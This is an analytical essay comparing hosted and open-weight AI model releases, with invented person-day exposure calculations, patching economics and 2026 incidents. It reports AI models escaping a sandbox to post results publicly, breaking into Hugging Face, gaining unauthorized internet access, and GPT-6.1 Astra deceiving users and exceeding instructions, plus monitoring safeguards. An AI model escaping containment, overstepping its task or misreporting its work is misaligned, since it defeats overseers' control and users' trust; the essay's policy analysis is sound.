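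If the same million people run their own copies, exposure continues after the developer publishes the fix. Suppose a share *q* of them never install it, and the others install it at a rate λ, the fraction of those still waiting who update each day. After *s* days, the share of people with the faulty version is *q* + (1 − *q*)e^(−λ*s*). Adding this up over the *t* days after the fix gives:

exposure after the fix = N[(1 − *q*)(1 − e^(−λ*t*))/λ + *qt*]

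Let *q* be 0.2 and λ be 0.02, so that a fifth of owners never update and about 2 percent of the remaining willing owners do so each day. Half of the willing owners then update within 35 days, and their average wait is 50 days. Over the first year after the fix, the total looks like this:

| Source of exposure (invented figures) | Calculation | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the fix | 1,000,000 × 5 | 5 million |
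| People who eventually update | 800,000 × about 50 | 40 million |
| People who never update | 200,000 × 365 | 73 million |
| Total | | 118 million |

This is almost 24 times the hosted exposure, and more than 60 percent of it comes from the fifth of owners who never update. Persuading some of them to update would therefore help more than getting the others to update sooner.

The total depends heavily on the invented numbers, as the next table shows. Hosted exposure stays at 5 million person-days throughout.

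| Change to the example | Open-weight exposure |
|---|---|
| None | 118 million |
| Willing owners update five times as fast | 86 million |
| Only 5 percent never update | 71 million |
| Both of these | 33 million |
| After the fix, about 1 percent of remaining users give up the model each day | 51 million |
| Nine in ten people use hosting companies that switch two days after the fix | 18 million |

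The last row may be the most realistic for a very large model, because few people have the hardware to run one. Even then, the 10% of users with private copies would account for almost two-thirds of the exposure.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that slow updating is a serious problem. Microsoft published a patch for a critical Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to attack more than 200,000 computers. Windows users at least had an official update service, which most owners of open-weight models lack.

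The example favors hosting by giving both models the same number of users. A popular hosted model can have far more users than any open-weight one, and a bad update reaches all of them, so exposure can be large even if the update is rolled back quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. If a fifth of them used ChatGPT on any given day, four days of general use would amount to 400 million person-days, more than three times the open-weight total in the example.

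### Exposure to a harmful update

Now suppose the original model is fine, but the developer releases a harmful update and withdraws it after one day. If the model is hosted, all one million users get the update, and total exposure is 1 million person-days.

Owners of open-weight copies get the update only if they choose to install it. At the same invented rates, about 15,800 people would install it during that day. They would have it for half a day on average, so their total exposure would be about 8,000 person-days, less than 1 percent of the hosted figure.

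But those 15,800 people still have the harmful version after the developer withdraws it. If they return to the old version as slowly as people install corrections, they will keep the harmful one for another 50 days on average. That adds about 792,000 person-days, for a total of 800,000, which is not much better than the hosted result. If they return after two days on average, the total is about 40,000 person-days.

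Having to choose whether to update therefore protects most people who wait, but does little for those who install the update early. People who wait also lose this protection if their software downloads the newest files automatically.

### What person-days leave out

Counting person-days gives the same weight to a chatbot that uses too many goblin metaphors as to one that praises people for stopping their medication. A fuller estimate would multiply the person-days by the chance that a user meets the fault on a given day and by the harm it does each time. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, the first example produces about 5,000 harmful encounters with the hosted model and 118,000 with the open copies. A trivial fault that lasts a year in open copies could still do less harm than a dangerous one that lasts a weekend in a hosted model.

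The average also obscures the users who want the fault. Suppose 100 of the million users have discovered that the model will help them write malicious software. A hosted fix stops them after five days, or 500 person-days of access. If they have open copies instead, none of them will install the fix, so a year later they will have had 37,000 person-days of access, 74 times as much. That figure is still too low, because they can pass the faulty version on to others. But someone who needs the model for only one afternoon can finish before either kind of fix arrives.

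Some harm remains after every copy of a model has been corrected. A rollback can't give back a job that someone quit on a chatbot's advice or restore the reputation of a bystander whom a bot falsely accused. The extent of such harm depends on how many times the model acted before anyone stopped it.

Agents make this more important because they can act directly on other people's systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test in which an internal model that could work for very long periods tried the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a useful new training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated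 environment meant to contain it, and then submitted its method publicly.

OpenAI quickly closed its model's submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, which had found the method there. OpenAI eventually paused internal access to the model after this and similar incidents, but that could not undo what the contestants had learned. The leak did little damage because it revealed only a training technique, but a leaked password or private medical file could have spread the same way.

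Stopping an agent quickly helps only if a person or a monitor notices in time that it should be stopped. In November 2026, OpenAI said that its Control Room system could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. But in the speedrun case, the useful time to intervene was the hour before the model got out.

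Preventing irreversible actions therefore matters more than being able to roll back the model. After the incidents, OpenAI built a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable when the overall result is not. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to look. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI replayed only a small set of cases and the model did not always repeat its earlier behavior.

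### Whether easy reversal makes companies less careful

A company that can undo a release has less reason to test it thoroughly first. Economists made a version of this argument about ordinary software long before ChatGPT. A company pays once to write a patch and almost nothing to copy it. A $1 million patch costs $10 per customer with 100,000 customers, but 10 cents with 10 million. A manufacturer that recalls a physical product pays for every item.

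*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses when to release a product and how much to spend on fixing it later. Because patches are cheap to copy, the firm has an incentive to release a buggier product early and patch it once it has more customers. The two choices reinforce each other, since a firm that invests more in patching can enter the market earlier. The 2006 version adds that, at comparable costs, a software monopolist releases its product with more bugs than a producer of physical goods would, but spends more on support afterwards.

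Releasing early can still benefit customers. In the same model, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, presumably because customers benefit from having a useful product sooner and the monopolist can't collect all of that benefit as revenue. When two firms compete, the one whose product offers customers more value releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and get better support.

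Hosted software is a closer comparison for hosted AI. Choudhary and Zhang (2015), in *Patching the Cloud*, compared vendors that run software for their customers with vendors whose customers run it themselves. According to the paper, a hosted vendor's best strategy is to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them, even though it pays a larger share of the costs that defects cause. The hosted vendor also earns more.

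Both papers derive their results from assumptions about costs and customers, so they show what a firm has reason to do, not how AI companies behave. Faults in AI models are also harder to patch than most software bugs. For example, Anthropic's 25-word limit, meant to reduce wordiness, made Claude worse at coding. The people harmed may also not be customers, like the woman Grok falsely accused of celebrating deaths in Texas. They have no subscription to cancel, so their losses may have little effect on the company's decision.

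The person-day figures show how the incentive could work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an extra week of testing costs a company $50,000 in delayed revenue and has a 1 in 10 chance of catching the fault in the first example. Suppose also that each person-day of exposure costs the company one cent in complaints and lost business.

| Form of release | Exposure if the tests miss the fault | Expected saving to the company from testing | Worth $50,000 to the company? |
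|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 5 million person-days | $5,000 | No |
| Open-weight | 118 million person-days | $118,000 | Yes |

The company would run the tests on the open-weight model but not on the hosted one. If each person-day cost the hosted model's users 20 cents, the tests would save those users $100,000 on average, so they would be better off if the company ran them. The open-weight row is probably too optimistic, though, because when someone else builds a product on an open-weight model, customers may complain to that business instead of the developer, which gives the developer less reason to test.

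OpenAI's behavior in 2025 fits the idea that companies are more cautious about releases they can't reverse. In April it launched the GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. In July it delayed its first open-weight model in years for the second time in four weeks, saying it needed more time to review high-risk areas. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that the company wanted extra safety tests because nobody can retract weights after release. The comparison is imperfect because a new model deserves more testing than a personality update, and the failure in April may have made the company more careful.

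Companies have a reason to be careful when a release is permanent, but they can still make mistakes. Microsoft's team forgot to test WizardLM-2 for toxicity before releasing it, even though the release was irreversible. Permanence also makes any such lapse more damaging.

OpenAI makes a different argument for releasing models before all their faults are known. In its July 2026 article on long-running models, the company says that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, and that test conditions never perfectly match real use. The speedrun submission and other failures appeared only when OpenAI ran the model internally. It wrote new tests based on those failures, and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use.

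If some faults appear only in use, delaying a release for more tests won't reveal them. A company then needs to be able to pause or roll back the model, and a hosted release lets it learn from real use without leaving the faulty version in circulation. This is probably the best reason to accept some faults at launch. But OpenAI found these problems by closely monitoring a limited group of users inside the company. That supports releasing a model to a few people first, which would have been much safer than giving the GPT-4o update to everyone within two days.

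Developers of open-weight models can also find and fix some faults by hosting the model for a limited group before publishing the weights. They wouldn't find faults that appear only after people retrain the model or remove its safeguards, and they can't fix those faults in copies people have already downloaded.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. It had intended to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized task and for telling users what work it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

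Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI found high levels of deception and that the model went beyond its instructions without checking with the user. The model had also become more persistent, which usually makes an agent more useful. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, writes that OpenAI had to balance this persistence against unauthorized behavior.

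OpenAI could have released the model and relied on a rollback, as it did with GPT-4o, but it didn't. This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that easy reversal makes companies careless. It is also consistent with OpenAI's argument about learning from real use, because that argument concerns faults that tests miss, and tests had already found this one.

A rollback was less useful for this type of fault than it would be for a chatbot that is merely annoying. An agent that exceeds its instructions can delete files or send messages before anyone intervenes. If it also misreports what it did, users are less likely to notice and complain, so the company will take longer to learn that it needs a rollback. Shelving the model avoided both problems, but it also delayed whatever improvements the model offered.

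One decision is weak evidence of how companies usually act, and OpenAI made this one under unusual pressure. Two of its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because one had exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, EconoTimes reports. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, and Beaumont describes new pressure on the industry to be accountable for misuse of its models. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have made the same decision without this pressure.

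A model did not have to behave perfectly for OpenAI to release it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than two months later, still tended to omit known obstacles from its reports, though this is less serious than acting without permission and hiding it. News reports on GPT-6.1 gave no test scores, so readers could not tell how far it had fallen short.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision. A different company, or OpenAI under different leaders, could release the model after seeing the same results. The public also learned of the decision from the Wall Street Journal before OpenAI confirmed it. Jackson's objection applies to rollbacks too, because the operator usually decides what counts as a fault, how serious it is, and whether to fix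 it.

### When each form of release is safer

The examples so far assume that the developer wants to correct a fault as soon as it finds one. The table below varies that assumption and the time taken to find the fault, using the same million users and invented rates of updating.

| Invented case | Hosted, person-days | Open-weight, person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Fault present at release, found after 5 days | 5 million | 118 million |
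| Fault present at release, found after 200 days | 200 million | 313 million |
| Harmful update that nobody recognizes for a year | 365 million | 252 million |
| Harmful update that users recognize at once, but the operator keeps for a year | Up to 365 million | Near zero |

Slow detection makes the two forms of release more alike, because most of the harm happens before anyone knows about the fault. In the second row, hosting still prevents 113 million person-days of exposure, but open-weight exposure is only about one and a half times the hosted figure. Hosting would do worse only if the fault went unnoticed for over 113 days longer in the hosted model than in open copies.

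Such a long gap is unlikely for an obvious fault. A hosting company can monitor conversations across its whole service, while the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see how people use it. Open weights may make subtler faults easier for outsiders to find, since they can inspect the model directly, as Unsloth did with Phi-4.

The last row depends on whether users can trust the operator. If an operator occasionally makes a mistake and reverses it within a day, each mistake accounts for a million person-days, and 113 of them would cancel the benefit of one prompt fix in the first row. But an operator that wants a harmful change has no reason to reverse it, and one such change left in place for 113 days would have the same effect. Musk's changes to Grok's political answers are closer to a deliberate change of this kind than to an accident, at least for people who think they made the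 answers worse. The table says "up to" because hosted users can leave, but many won't know that anything has changed.

People who keep their own copies of a model don't have to trust the developer's later decisions. This is the best argument for open release when it comes to post-release changes, especially for research that others need to repeat. People with copies still have to trust the original weights, since any bias the developer trained into the model will be in every copy.

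Owners who update more readily are less exposed to the original fault but more exposed to harmful updates. If owners updated five times as fast and only 5 percent never did, exposure to the original fault would fall from 118 million to 33 million person-days, but exposure to the harmful update in the third row would rise from 252 million to 337 million, close to the hosted figure. Owners do best if they test each update before installing it and install the good ones quickly. A hospital with its own technical staff might manage this, but a hobbyist probably wouldn't.

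The case for hosting is much stronger for dangerous capabilities, because the people who most need to lose access are the least willing to update their own copies. An untrustworthy operator could still misuse a hosted model or restore access to it, but a government can order one company to shut a model down, which it can't do with thousands of unidentified people who have copies.
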